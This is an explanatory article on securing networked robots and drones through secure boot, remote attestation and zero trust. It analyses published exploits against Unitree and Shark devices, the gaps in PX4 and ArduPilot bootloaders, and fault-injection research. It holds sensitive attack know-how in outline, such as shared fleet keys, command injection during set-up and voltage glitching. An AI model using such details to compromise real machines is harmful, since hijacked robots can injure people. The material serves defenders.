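# Zero-trust architectures, secure boot and remote attestation for networked robots and drones

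## The parts of a networked robot and who can attack them

A networked robot is a computer-controlled machine that moves and exchanges data with other computers by radio, over a local network or over the internet. Examples include delivery drones, four-legged inspection robots, humanoids and household vacuum cleaners. An intruder who takes over a robot's software also controls its movements. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, calculates that a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres per second carries about 225 joules of kinetic energy, roughly that of a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres.

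Engineers protect networked robots and drones by checking startup software, incoming messages, updates from the supplier and each request for access. The protection each check can provide depends on which computers the robot contains and which parts of the system the attacker can reach.

### The computers in a drone and in a ground robot

A more capable drone contains two computers. The flight controller is a microcontroller board, typically running the open-source PX4 or ArduPilot firmware. Its control loop reads the motion sensors many times a second and sets the speed of each motor. The onboard computer is a more powerful Linux machine that handles perception, planning and neural networks. It sends target positions or velocities to the flight controller, so an attacker who controls the onboard computer can steer the aircraft within whatever limits the flight controller enforces. An attacker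 who controls the flight controller can remove those limits.

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes the links between these computers and the outside world. Commands usually arrive by radio at 2.4 or 5.8 GHz, or over a 4G or 5G network when the drone flies beyond its operator's sight, and telemetry and video often return on the same bands. At the other end is the ground station, the computer and software people use to plan missions and send commands, such as ordering a take-off, uploading a route or changing flight settings. Every command passes through the radio modules, so a compromised module can drop messages or, if nothing authenticates them, rewrite them. The drone gets its position from a GPS receiver, and because civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, a forged signal can mislead the drone even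 when its software is intact.

The manufacturer's cloud may relay commands, store video and record which account owns each machine. Its update server has the widest reach of any part, even though it sends no steering commands, because it supplies the software that the other parts run.

A ground robot has much the same layout. Motor controllers in the wheels or joints handle fast, low-level control, an onboard computer sends them movement commands, and a phone app often replaces the ground station. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) calls robots "networks of networks" and uses a teardown of the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, as an example. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports that the G1's main processor has eight cores and 8 GB of memory and runs a supervising program that manages 26 background services.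 The sensors publish their data unencrypted over DDS, the publish-subscribe network layer on which the robot framework ROS 2 usually runs. The phone app connects over Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. The robot also has a standing internet connection, which it uses to report its state to outside servers every 300 seconds and to coordinate software updates, which are weakly protected (see the section on updates).

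### Four positions for an attacker

The easiest place to attack from is the radio link or the local network, where an attacker can listen, inject messages and block them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity agency in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes how the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces, exchanged messages with its operator without any cryptographic protection. An attacker on the same network could disconnect the operator and prevent him from regaining control. Cryptography can expose forged messages, but it cannot prevent jamming. When a drone's channel is jammed, it uses a fallback such as hovering, landing or flying home.

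An attacker may instead control one component, such as a camera service, an add-on module or the operator's phone. The damage then depends on what the other components accept from it. *CVE-2026-27509*, from Croatia's computer emergency team CERT.hr, describes an unauthenticated DDS channel on some firmware versions of Unitree's Go2 robot dog. Any participant on the network could use this channel to plant a program. The program ran as root, the Linux account with unlimited rights, when someone pressed the controller key assigned to it, and the assignment survived restarts.

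An attacker with physical possession of the robot can also open the case, read the memory chips, connect to debugging ports or try fault injection. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found exposed debugging ports on the G1. Fault injection means disturbing a chip, for instance through its supply voltage, so that it skips or miscalculates a step. The attacker doesn't need to steal a robot, because anyone can buy one of the same model and take it apart.

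The fourth position is inside the supplier's servers. A dishonest employee or an intruder may hold it, and sometimes a flaw gives an ordinary customer the same access. An attacker in this position does not need to be near the robot. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a games controller and found that he could also access thousands of other people's machines. Sabouri notes that Unitree robots kept a continuous connection to the manufacturer through the tunnelling service CloudSail, which could have given someone access to the robots without the operator's knowledge.

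In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community launched a database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that 897 of the 1,134 assessed records describe flaws an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, and only 8 describe flaws that require touching the hardware. Because the database covers published flaws, these figures are a poor guide to how often real attackers open a machine. They also don't show when physical access to one robot makes remote attacks on others possible. A researcher who extracts a secret from one robot on a workbench may then be able to attack every robot of that model by radio, and the published record will show a radio attack.

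### The cryptographic terms

A *hash* is a short number that a computer calculates from a file of any length. The common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash. In practice, nobody can find two files with the same hash, so comparing the firmware's hash with a known-good one, the *reference value*, reveals a change of even a single bit. A hash alone doesn't show who made the file.

A *message authentication code* adds a secret key. The sender computes a tag t = MAC(k, m) from the key k and the message m, and the receiver, who holds the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Anyone who can check a tag can therefore also forge one. This matters for MAVLink, the usual message protocol between drones and ground stations, because its signing option uses a shared key.

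A *digital signature* removes that weakness by using two keys. The signer uses a private key sk to compute the signature s = Sign(sk, m) on a message m. Anyone with the matching public key pk can run Verify(pk, m, s), which accepts or rejects the signature. A manufacturer can put the public key into a million robots, and a person who opens one learns nothing that helps them sign false firmware.

A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a name, such as a robot's serial number. The robot presents its certificate and then signs a fresh random number to show that it holds the matching private key. This establishes only the robot's identity, not what it is allowed to do, which is a matter of authorization.

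A chain of checks starts at the *root of trust*, the hardware or unchangeable code whose correct behaviour all later checks depend on. It is often a small program in read-only memory, together with a public key, or the key's hash, stored in fuses that the factory can set only once. No earlier check covers the root of trust, and a software update usually cannot repair it.

A *TPM*, or Trusted Platform Module, is a chip or firmware component that holds keys and signs records of which software the machine has loaded. Other programs can request a signature but cannot read the private key. An intruder with root therefore cannot copy the key, but may still be able to request signatures while the intrusion lasts.

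A *trusted execution environment* is a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system, such as the "secure world" of Arm's TrustZone. Code that handles keys can run there, out of reach of an intruder with root access to Linux.

Three larger protections build on these parts. *Secure boot* is a start-up process in which each stage checks the next stage's digital signature and runs that stage only if the signature is valid. *Remote attestation* is a protocol by which a device sends another party signed evidence of what software it is running, so that party can check remotely whether the device is still running what its owner installed. *Zero trust* is a design that decides whether to allow each request based on identity, device state and policy, rather than trusting it because of its network location.

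### UniPwn: one key for every robot

The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in Unitree's Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and G1 and H1 humanoids, on 20 September 2025. It was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that IEEE Spectrum knew of, according to the magazine's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

The attacker only needed to be within Bluetooth range. Unitree's robots, like many others, use Bluetooth during first set-up, when the owner gives the robot the name and password of a Wi-Fi network. Unitree encrypted these messages, but with a key that it had written into the firmware of every unit, and Makris had published that key in July. To authenticate a sender, the robot only checked that the sender could encrypt one fixed word with that key. The robot was also vulnerable to command injection, in which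 a program passes text from outside to the operating system as part of a command, so instructions disguised as Wi-Fi details ran on the robot as root. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the problem is widespread because all Unitree models use firmware derived from a single codebase.

The researchers described the flaw as wormable, meaning that an infected robot could look for others in Bluetooth range and take them over without anyone's help. Their published proof of concept only restarted a robot, so they had inferred the worm from the design but not yet demonstrated it. The inference was well founded, because every robot had a Bluetooth radio and the same key, with no secret of its own.

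Makris and Finisterre first wrote to Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to keep the robots on isolated Wi-Fi and disable Bluetooth, saying, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." He and his colleagues nevertheless judged the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. They also wrote that it has no hard-coded secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the two fleet-wide keys they report in the same paper, one for Bluetooth and one for configuration files.

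### UniBLEed: Bluetooth, cloud, app and firmware

Eleven months later the researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, a second way to gain root access, this one on the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the plain G1. This time each robot had its own Bluetooth key, which it released only in encrypted form and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes the rest of the attack. Any device in range could request the encrypted key without pairing. In normal use the owner's phone app sends the encrypted key to the cloud and receives the decrypted key in return. The cloud required a logged-in Unitree account, which is free, but did not check that the account owned the robot.

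An attacker with the key could reach the robot's Wi-Fi set-up functions. One set-up script copied outside text into a settings file without checking it, so the attacker could make the robot join a network of their choosing. A memory error, in which a program writes past the end of the space reserved for a message, then gave the attacker root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. The security firm VulnCheck's advisory, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, lists the weakness classes as an out-of-bounds write and missing authentication. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) rates the severity at 7.7 out of 10 for firmware up to version 1.5.2.

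Laflamme also found a separate path from the local network that gives root access by itself. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-76639* attributes it to an unauthenticated bridge to the robot's internal DDS traffic, a key that every program on the robot could read, and an upload function that could write files where it should not have. Laflamme's Bluetooth demonstration used part of this path to find where the Bluetooth program sat in memory.

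Once in control, an attacker could watch through the cameras, replace the onboard neural networks or switch off collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). An infected G1 could also attack a neighbouring one by requesting its encrypted package and having the cloud decrypt it. Laflamme confirmed this mechanism on two robots in one room, but how far an outbreak would spread through a warehouse is unknown.

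Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, before publication. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), an attacker using the cloud route has since needed either an account bound to the target robot or a key obtained beforehand. The second condition leaves a gap because the memory error was in the robot's firmware, and at the end of August nobody had confirmed a version that fixed it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack chain, although Laflamme has not checked the fix.

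### Which protection would have stopped which step

An attacker who extracts the key from one robot can compromise the whole fleet if every robot shares that key, but only that one robot if each has its own. Sabouri contrasts Unitree's robots, which share credentials across the fleet, with Boston Dynamics' Spot, which uses a separate key in each device, though the comparison relies only on public documentation.

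UniBLEed shows that separate keys fail if a server gives them to the wrong person. Shark's robot vacuums had a different flaw. Each vacuum identified itself to Amazon's cloud with a digital certificate, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, the access policy did not confine a certificate to its own device. An attacker could therefore use a certificate taken from one vacuum to command others in the same cloud region. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, reports that about 674,000 devices in one region responded to a probe during 24 hours, which measures exposure rather than break-ins. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the flaw on its servers on 20 July 2026.

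| Step | Weakness | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn: pass the Bluetooth check | One published key for the fleet | A separate key for each robot and a fresh challenge at each connection |
| UniPwn: run commands as root | Unchecked Wi-Fi details | Input checks and fewer rights for the set-up program |
| UniBLEed: request the encrypted key | No Bluetooth pairing | Authentication before the robot answers |
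| UniBLEed: have the cloud decrypt it | No check of ownership | Authorization of each request, as in zero trust |
| UniBLEed: gain root | Memory error | Bounds checks or a memory-safe language |
| Both: infect the next robot | The first robot can use or obtain its neighbour's key | Separate keys that the cloud releases only to the owner |
| Both: remain after a restart | Altered start-up files | Secure boot, if its signatures cover those files |

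Secure boot would not have prevented either takeover. The faulty set-up programs were Unitree's own, and a manufacturer's signature verifies whether or not the program is faulty. If remote attestation reports only what the robot loaded at start-up, it also misses attacks that change only working memory, because the hashes still match their reference values.

Secure boot and remote attestation become useful once an attacker tries to keep access to the robot. Makris warned that an attacker could hide a program in the robot's start-up routine and disable the installation of new firmware. Secure boot that covers the start-up files would reject the altered ones at the next restart, and attestation would reveal them to the owner. The attacker would then have to break in again after each restart, which remains possible until the manufacturer fixes the original flaw.

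## Secure boot on flight controllers

PX4 and ArduPilot both offer secure boot, but neither turns it on by default. To use it, a drone manufacturer has to build a special bootloader, install it on each flight controller and sign every firmware release. The *bootloader* is a small program that runs first after power-on and starts the main firmware, which contains the control loop, command handling and failsafe logic. An ordinary bootloader starts whatever firmware it finds.

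### How PX4 checks its firmware

PX4's *Bootloader Secure Boot* describes the process for the FMU-v6X, a common flight controller design:

1. After a reset, the processor runs the bootloader. Together with the signature-checking code and the manufacturer's public key, it fits in one 128 KB sector of flash memory.
2. The bootloader reads a table of contents at a fixed offset from the start of the main firmware. On the FMU-v6X the table has two entries. BOOT gives the start and end of the firmware, and SIG1 gives the location of a 64-byte signature that follows it. The table also shows which stored public key to use.
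3. The bootloader verifies the signature over the BOOT region with ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. The region covers all the firmware's code and built-in data. It also includes the table of contents, so an attacker who edits the table to redirect the check invalidates the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the bootloader jumps to the firmware. If not, it waits for someone to upload another image over USB, and the drone can't fly.

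The bootloader holds only the public key, so it cannot generate signatures. PX4's documentation therefore describes the third step loosely when it states that the bootloader "computes an ed25519 signature over the BOOT region" and compares the result with the stored signature.

The arithmetic of ed25519 shows how a device can check a signature that it could not have made. The scheme uses a fixed point B on an elliptic curve. The manufacturer's private key is a number a, and its public key is the point A = aB. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate a from A. To sign firmware M, the manufacturer derives a secret number r from its key material and M, and then calculates:

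- R = rB
- h = H(R, A, M), where H is a hash function
- S = r + ha, reduced modulo the order of B

The signature is the pair (R, S), each part 32 bytes long. The bootloader recomputes h from the firmware in its memory and tests whether SB = R + hA. For a genuine signature the two sides are equal, because SB = rB + haB. If one bit of the firmware changes, h changes and the equation fails. To make it hold again, an attacker would need a new S, and calculating S requires the secret scalar a.

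PX4's upload tool also has the bootloader check the signature before the final restart, so that the user sees an error message instead of a drone that silently fails to start. Firmware can pass this check and still fail to boot. A manufacturer can configure the bootloader to report success without checking anything. For boards that keep firmware on an SD card or similar storage, which the processor cannot read directly, PX4 supports a separately signed table of contents, and the upload check covers only that table. At start-up, the bootloader verifies the table, copies parts of the firmware into working memory where needed, and checks the signatures of the copies. It checks only the parts marked for checking in the table, so the manufacturer has to mark every part that matters.

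### ArduPilot's keys

ArduPilot uses much the same design. Its bootloader holds up to ten public keys and starts firmware whose signature matches any of them, according to *How make Signed Firmware from official Ardupilot using Cryptography* (2023), a repost of the project's signing instructions. ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* states that manufacturers normally have up to two key pairs for their own use. If the firmware is unsigned, the board stays in the bootloader indefinitely. A developer seeking Indian regulatory approval for a drone reported in the forum thread *Firmware code checksum, parameter checksum, and RSA firmware signing support* that a CubeOrange flight controller rejected both unsigned and altered firmware.

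Three of the keys belong to ArduPilot by default, although a build option leaves them out. According to the signing instructions, they are included so that owners can return to a standard ArduPilot release and are not left without updates if the manufacturer stops providing them. In practice, owners cannot return to a standard release just by installing the public download. In the forum thread *Understanding the expected behaviour after secure firmware*, a CubeOrange owner reported that a board with a secure bootloader would not start after a standard release was loaded, and another user explained that ArduPilot does not sign its public downloads. Owners have to ask the developers for a signed copy, which ArduPilot describes as a "rescue" service that a selected senior developer can provide.

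The default keys also increase the number of people a manufacturer must trust. Someone who stole one of ArduPilot's private keys could sign firmware for every board that still had the matching public key, whichever company made the drone. A manufacturer that removes the keys avoids this risk, but its customers then depend on it entirely for new firmware.

### Settings, scripts and missions

The signature covers the firmware, but much of a drone's behaviour depends on data stored elsewhere. *Parameters* are adjustable settings such as speed limits and the response to a low battery. An attacker who can change them may be able to make a drone hover instead of flying home when it loses its radio link, without altering the signed code. The boot check also doesn't cover missions, which come from the ground station, or the onboard computer, which has its own boot process (see the next section).

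The SD card is a particular weakness because someone who can write to it can reconfigure a drone whose firmware passes every check. PX4's *System Startup* explains that two files on the card can set parameters and start additional programs each time the flight controller boots. An older version of the page describes a third file that replaces the entire start-up sequence. MathWorks, whose modelling software can generate code for PX4 boards, warns users to check the card for such a file because it overrides the default script. PX4's secure boot instructions don't include a step for disabling these files.

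ArduPilot's *Security* describes a similar exposure through the SD card, which can hold Lua scripts and which an attacker can reach by hand or through MAVLink's file transfer function. ArduPilot trusts all of the flight controller's inputs by default, including the card, the USB port and the ground station. Its documentation recommends signing MAVLink messages, but the USB port does not support signing, so a manufacturer may have to disable MAVLink on that port.

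Manufacturers can also move some of this data into the signed firmware. ArduPilot lets them build in Lua scripts and mark parameters as read-only in the built-in defaults. The developer seeking Indian approval wanted ArduPilot to report a checksum of the safety-critical parameters. Other forum members replied that a checksum of all parameters would be useless because some, such as calibration values and flight statistics, change in normal use. They recommended making the few that must never change read-only. Read-only parameters offer stronger protection because a checksum only reveals a change after it has happened.

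### What locks the bootloader

The bootloader is the root of trust in both designs, but it sits in ordinary rewritable flash memory and no earlier stage checks it, so the protection depends on nobody being able to overwrite it. In Espressif's *Secure Boot v2*, by contrast, a program in the ESP32-H2 chip's read-only memory verifies the bootloader's signature before running it. PX4 and ArduPilot boards mostly use STM32 microcontrollers from STMicroelectronics instead.

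A *debug probe* can overwrite the secure bootloader. This inexpensive tool connects to pins on the circuit board and reads or writes the chip's memory directly, without going through the firmware. PX4's instructions call for one to install the secure bootloader. An attacker with the same tool and an unlocked board could install a bootloader that doesn't verify the firmware. SamB, a user on PX4's forum, tried to secure a Pixhawk 2 Cube and found that anyone could still replace the bootloader by hand.

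STM32 chips have a lock called read-out protection. Level 1 blocks a debug probe from reading the flash memory, but someone with a probe can still remove the protection, which erases the chip. SEGGER's *ST STM32U0 Option Bytes Programming* describes this behaviour for a related chip family. Erasure protects any secrets in the firmware, but an attacker can then install a new bootloader on the empty chip. Level 2 permanently closes the debug connection. The README for an older PX4 bootloader therefore states that secure boot on STM32 requires at least level 2, and warns that this level cannot be reversed.

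*Bootloader Secure Boot* does not include this locking step. A manufacturer that follows only those instructions gets a flight controller that rejects unsigned firmware over USB but remains open to anyone with a debug probe. This is still useful against a remote attacker or a customer who loads the wrong file, but it offers little protection once somebody has opened the case.

The running firmware can also replace the bootloader. Users usually install ArduPilot's secure bootloader by sending a MAVLink command that tells the firmware to write a bootloader image embedded in it. PX4's *Bootloader Update* describes a similar function on some boards. The new bootloader is part of firmware that has already passed the signature check, so an attacker cannot simply substitute another one. However, the function works only if running code can write to the bootloader's part of the flash memory. An attacker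 who exploits a memory error in the firmware might be able to write there too, and the change would survive a restart. Google's *Firmware Write Protection*, written for microcontrollers in ChromeOS devices, requires write protection on the permanent firmware before the updatable firmware starts, which prevents this kind of attack.

Many STM32 chips have a built-in USB loading mode (DFU) that can write new software to the chip. An ArduPilot flight controller with a secure bootloader also refuses commands to switch into this mode. The refusal happens in software, so it has no effect on a debug probe.

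### Test keys, lost keys and old firmware

PX4's source code includes a test key pair so that developers can try out secure boot. If a manufacturer forgets to replace the test keys, anyone can download the private key and sign firmware that its drones will accept. PX4's documentation tells manufacturers to generate their own keys "in order to protect the public key", but a public key needs no protection, and the actual risk is the published private key.

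A manufacturer that loses its private key can no longer sign updates and, according to PX4, will need a debug probe to recover each drone. If the chip is locked at level 2, even a probe can't recover it. The drone will keep running its last signed firmware, but the manufacturer can never fix a flaw in it. Manufacturers that use this lock, the strongest available, therefore need secure backups of the signing key. If a drone has ArduPilot's default keys, ArduPilot's developers can sign replacement firmware.

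Neither project documents any anti-rollback mechanism. The bootloader checks who signed the firmware, but not whether a newer version exists. If a manufacturer signs version 1, discovers a serious flaw and releases version 2, the signature on version 1 remains valid. An attacker with access to the USB port can then reinstall version 1 and exploit the flaw. The table of contents in PX4's older README has a "version" field, but this refers to the cryptographic format and the README reserves it for vendors' own use. The bootloader does not compare it with a stored minimum firmware version.

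A proper anti-rollback check needs such a minimum, kept in memory that an attacker cannot reset. Manufacturers can partly achieve the same effect by withdrawing keys. Nordic Semiconductor's *Signature keys* describes a bootloader for another family of microcontrollers that invalidates earlier public keys once it receives firmware signed with a later one, so images signed with the earlier keys no longer start. ArduPilot's bootloader has room for several keys, and the developer seeking Indian approval reported removing and updating keys through MAVLink commands. A manufacturer could sign a critical update with a new key and then remove the old one from every drone. Each such update would use up a key, and the protection would fail on any drone that missed the removal command.

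### Fault injection against PX4's failsafe code

Secure boot also assumes that the processor executes its instructions correctly. Fault injection breaks this assumption. It can make the chip skip an instruction, which may be the one that decides whether a check has passed.

*Glitch in the Sky* (Hsiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at the University of California, Irvine, that attacked PX4 control code while it was running, rather than the boot check. The tests targeted the failsafe logic, which decides what a drone does when it loses its radio link or its battery runs low. The firmware can be genuine and correctly signed in such an attack, so it would pass secure boot.

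The researchers examined three situations: a lost radio link and a critically low battery, which should each make the drone return to its launch point, and an emergency battery level, which should make it land immediately. They first used a simulator called ARMORY to inject faults into the compiled code, for example by skipping an instruction or flipping a bit in a processor register. In the emergency battery case, 1,363 of 26,976 simulated faults (about 5 per cent) were exploitable. This is not the success rate of a real attack, because the simulator places each fault exactly where the researchers want it, whereas a voltage pulse disturbs the chip in ways that are hard to control.

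The physical tests used an STM32F407-Discovery, a development board whose processor is in the same family as those in many flight controllers. A ChipWhisperer, a tool for security testing, briefly pulled down the supply voltage at chosen moments. Some pulses only reset the chip, while others changed the failsafe decision, most often so that the code chose no action. Longer pulses made both resets and changed decisions more likely. In the emergency battery test, the successful attempts clustered in a window of about 125 nanoseconds. The paper charts these outcomes by timing and pulse length but gives no overall success rate for the hardware tests.

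The experiment was easier than an attack on a real drone would be. The researchers removed the layer of PX4 that connects the failsafe code to the rest of the system, and the test program sent the ChipWhisperer a signal just before the vulnerable code ran. They imagine an attacker who works out the timing on an identical model, then intercepts a flight controller during delivery and hides a small circuit board inside its case. They did not build this implant, which would have to detect the right moment without a signal from the target, while the flight controller was doing its other work.

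The effect on flight was also milder than the paper's warnings about hijacking suggest. The researchers ran PX4 in a flight simulator and forced the failsafe decision to "none", as a successful pulse would. After a lost radio link or a critical battery warning, the drone hovered instead of returning home. At the emergency battery level it still landed, apparently because PX4 gives landing a higher priority elsewhere in its code. An attacker might keep a drone from flying home, which could be enough to steal it, but the simulation did not show that the attacker could steer it.

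Hsiao and colleagues propose only one countermeasure, designing hardware and software together, and do not test a specific defence. Engineers commonly protect other chips with voltage monitors, random delays and repeated checks, so that a single well-timed pulse is not enough. These measures make an attack harder but not impossible.

### Why capture matters

An attacker with the drone on a workbench can try thousands of pulses, whereas one targeting a drone in flight may get only one chance, and a badly timed pulse may reset the flight controller. On the workbench, a check that resists almost every pulse may still fail within a day. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, that chance is 63 per cent after 200 attempts and more than 99 per cent after 1,000.

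The security company IOActive tried this kind of attack on the DJI Mavic Pro, a commercial drone with signed and encrypted firmware, secure boot and a trusted execution environment. IOActive's *Applying Fault Injection to the Firmware Update Process of a Drone* (2023) describes removing the circuit board, connecting an external power supply and disturbing the processor with electromagnetic pulses. The researchers bypassed the signature check in less than 0.5 per cent of attempts. They wanted to recover the firmware's encryption key, which required tens of thousands of measurements, so this rate was too low. It would be less of an obstacle to an attacker who needs only one bypass.

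The team then aimed its pulses at a different step in the update process and corrupted the memory of a running program, which put data of the team's choosing into the processor's registers. They did not run their own code, which they described as the next step. IOActive expects that an attacker who did so could take full control of that drone, read its sensitive data and possibly extract encryption keys.

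Synacktiv's *How to voltage fault injection* lists earlier attacks on other devices that defeated read-out protection on STM32 chips and secure boot on a MediaTek processor. None of these experiments targeted the PX4 or ArduPilot bootloader, so it is unknown how many attempts a bypass there would take. The STM32 attacks are still relevant because both projects' bootloaders run on that family of chips, where read-out protection keeps out debug probes.

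Drones are unusually easy to capture because they fly out of their operators' sight and crash or land in places the operators do not control. An attacker can also make a drone land by jamming its radio link, if it is programmed to land when the link is lost. Attackers rarely get hold of a server in a locked room, but a military or delivery fleet should expect to lose some of its aircraft.

When an attacker captures a drone, the damage depends on what its flight controller stores. Reading the bootloader's public keys does not endanger other drones, but reading a MAVLink key shared across the fleet would (see the section on authenticating commands). The attacker can also study the firmware for flaws that can be exploited remotely.

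Someone who intends to return the drone to its owner could swap the whole flight controller for one that runs modified firmware and reports the expected firmware details, which is easier than fault injection. A participant in the forum discussion about Indian approval pointed out this attack, which secure boot on the original board cannot prevent. The participant suggested giving the genuine board a secret key, which it would use to prove its identity and would lose if anyone installed unsigned firmware.

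## Secure boot on the onboard computer

An onboard computer runs far more software than a flight controller, so its boot chain has more stages and needs more keys. Many robots and drones use an NVIDIA Jetson, a small module that combines Arm processor cores with a graphics processor for neural networks and whose recent generations include Orin and Thor. Unlike an STM32 flight controller, a Jetson starts from code that is part of the chip.

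### From the boot ROM to Linux

This first program, the boot ROM, runs on a small processor that handles start-up before the main cores come on. According to NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano Boot Flow*, it reads a table containing the size, memory address and hash of the next programs, then loads and verifies them. A separate security controller holds the keys and does the cryptography. With every check turned on, the chain on an Orin looks like this:

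| Stage | What it does | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Loads and checks the first bootloader | Nobody's, because it is part of the chip |
| MB1 | Sets up memory, voltages and internal firewalls | NVIDIA's |
| MB2 | Continues start-up on the main cores | The robot manufacturer's |
| OP-TEE | Guards keys in an isolated part of the processor | The robot manufacturer's |
| UEFI | Finds, checks and starts Linux | The robot manufacturer's |
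| Linux kernel and initrd | Unlock the disk and start the robot's programs | The robot manufacturer's, with a separate UEFI key |

A robot manufacturer can configure MB1 through a table but cannot change its code, so it has to trust NVIDIA for that stage. NVIDIA's *Boot ROM Core Concept* says the storage can hold up to four complete sets of boot software. If one set fails to start, the chip resets and tries another, so a failed update does not necessarily disable the robot.

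OP-TEE, the trusted operating system, runs in the secure world of Arm's TrustZone. At Linux's request, it can load small programs called trusted applications, one of which supplies the key to the robot's encrypted disk. According to OE4T, a community project that builds Linux systems for Jetson, these applications must also be signed. OP-TEE checks the signatures with a public key compiled into it.

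### What fusing makes permanent

A manufacturer has to put its own key into each chip before the boot ROM will insist on the manufacturer's signature. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes the process. The manufacturer generates a key pair and burns the hash of the public key, F = H(pk), into one-way fuses. The boot software m carries the full public key pk and a signature s. At start-up the chip makes two checks:

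- H(pk) = F
- Verify(pk, m, s) accepts

The first check rejects altered software signed with a different key, because that key's hash doesn't match the one stored in the fuses. If an attacker keeps the genuine public key, the second check fails because the signature wasn't made with the matching private key. Storing a hash instead of the full key also saves space, since the fuse field takes 64 bytes and the RSA public key in NVIDIA's Orin example takes 384.

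Each fuse is a bit that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. A fuse field with the value 1 (binary 001) can become 3 (011) or 5 (101), but not 4 (100), because that would require clearing the last bit. Burning another fuse, SecurityMode, blocks nearly all later fuse writes, although some fields reserved for the manufacturer remain writable.

After that, the manufacturer cannot remove its key or return the board to an unsecured state. As with a locked flight controller, if the manufacturer loses the private key, it cannot sign new boot software for that board, and anyone who steals the key can sign boot software for every robot with the same hash. Thor reduces both risks because it supports 16 public keys, any of which can verify a boot image, and the manufacturer can revoke the first 15. Its fuses store one hash computed from the hashes of all 16 keys.

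Mistakes in burning fuses are also permanent. The Orin edition of NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* warns that burning interdependent fuses in the wrong order might leave the device unusable. NVIDIA recommends doing a trial run that burns nothing, then burning all the fuses in one operation.

### Where the hardware-rooted chain ends

The fuses protect the chain only as far as UEFI, the firmware that starts the operating system. UEFI then checks Linux with its own keys, which the manufacturer must create and install separately. According to NVIDIA's *UEFI Secure Boot*, the platform key authorizes changes to the key exchange keys, which authorize changes to a database called db. UEFI runs a file only if its signing certificate is in db and not in dbx, the list of revoked certificates and files.

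If a manufacturer burns the fuses but does not set up the UEFI keys, the robot's UEFI will be genuine but will still start an altered Linux kernel. Canonical's *Setup secure boot*, a guide to running Ubuntu on Jetson, covers only the UEFI keys and notes that they do not protect any code that runs before UEFI. On a robot with only those keys, an attacker who can rewrite the boot storage could replace UEFI itself, along with its checks. NVIDIA strongly recommends using both the fuses and the UEFI keys.

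The UEFI checks are harder to turn off if the manufacturer enables them while first installing the software, because turning them off then requires reinstalling it. If the manufacturer enables them later from within Linux, someone with the right permissions can turn them off by resetting the keys in the UEFI menu, and an administrator can do so from Linux with a prepared file. NVIDIA therefore recommends enabling them during installation for production devices and from Linux only for development.

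### Protecting the root file system

UEFI checks the signatures of only the program that launches Linux and its configuration file, the kernel, a description of the hardware, and the *initrd*, a small temporary file system whose scripts unlock and open the main disk. These signatures don't cover the *root file system* on the main disk, which holds everything else, including the ROS 2 programs that steer the robot. An intruder with root access could hide a program among the start-up services there, as Makris warned about Unitree's robots, and every signature in the boot chain would still be valid.

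Disk encryption stops a thief from removing the disk and reading it in another computer, but once the robot has unlocked the disk, an intruder with root access can change files as easily as on an unencrypted one. Kaiser's *Security Advisory* describes how NVIDIA's software can encrypt the root file system the first time the computer starts and later obtain the passphrase from a trusted application.

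A *hash tree* can detect such changes. The Linux component dm-verity divides the disk into blocks, hashes each one, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until a single *root hash* represents the whole disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page gives an example with 32,768 blocks of 4,096 bytes each. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in one block. The tree therefore needs 256 blocks for the hashes of the data, 2 blocks for the hashes of those blocks, and 1 block at the top. The tree takes up less than 1 per cent of the space that the data does.

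When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the tree, checking each level up to the root hash. For N blocks, the tree has about log₁₂₈ N levels, rounded up, so a 64 GB disk needs only four. To hide a one-byte change, an attacker would have to change a hash at every level, including the root hash. Because the kernel checks blocks as programs read them, the robot can start without first hashing its entire disk.

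The root hash has to come from somewhere the attacker cannot change. The manufacturer can put it in the signed initrd, or sign it and have the kernel check the signature with a built-in key. Either method connects the root file system to the chain of trust that began in the boot ROM.

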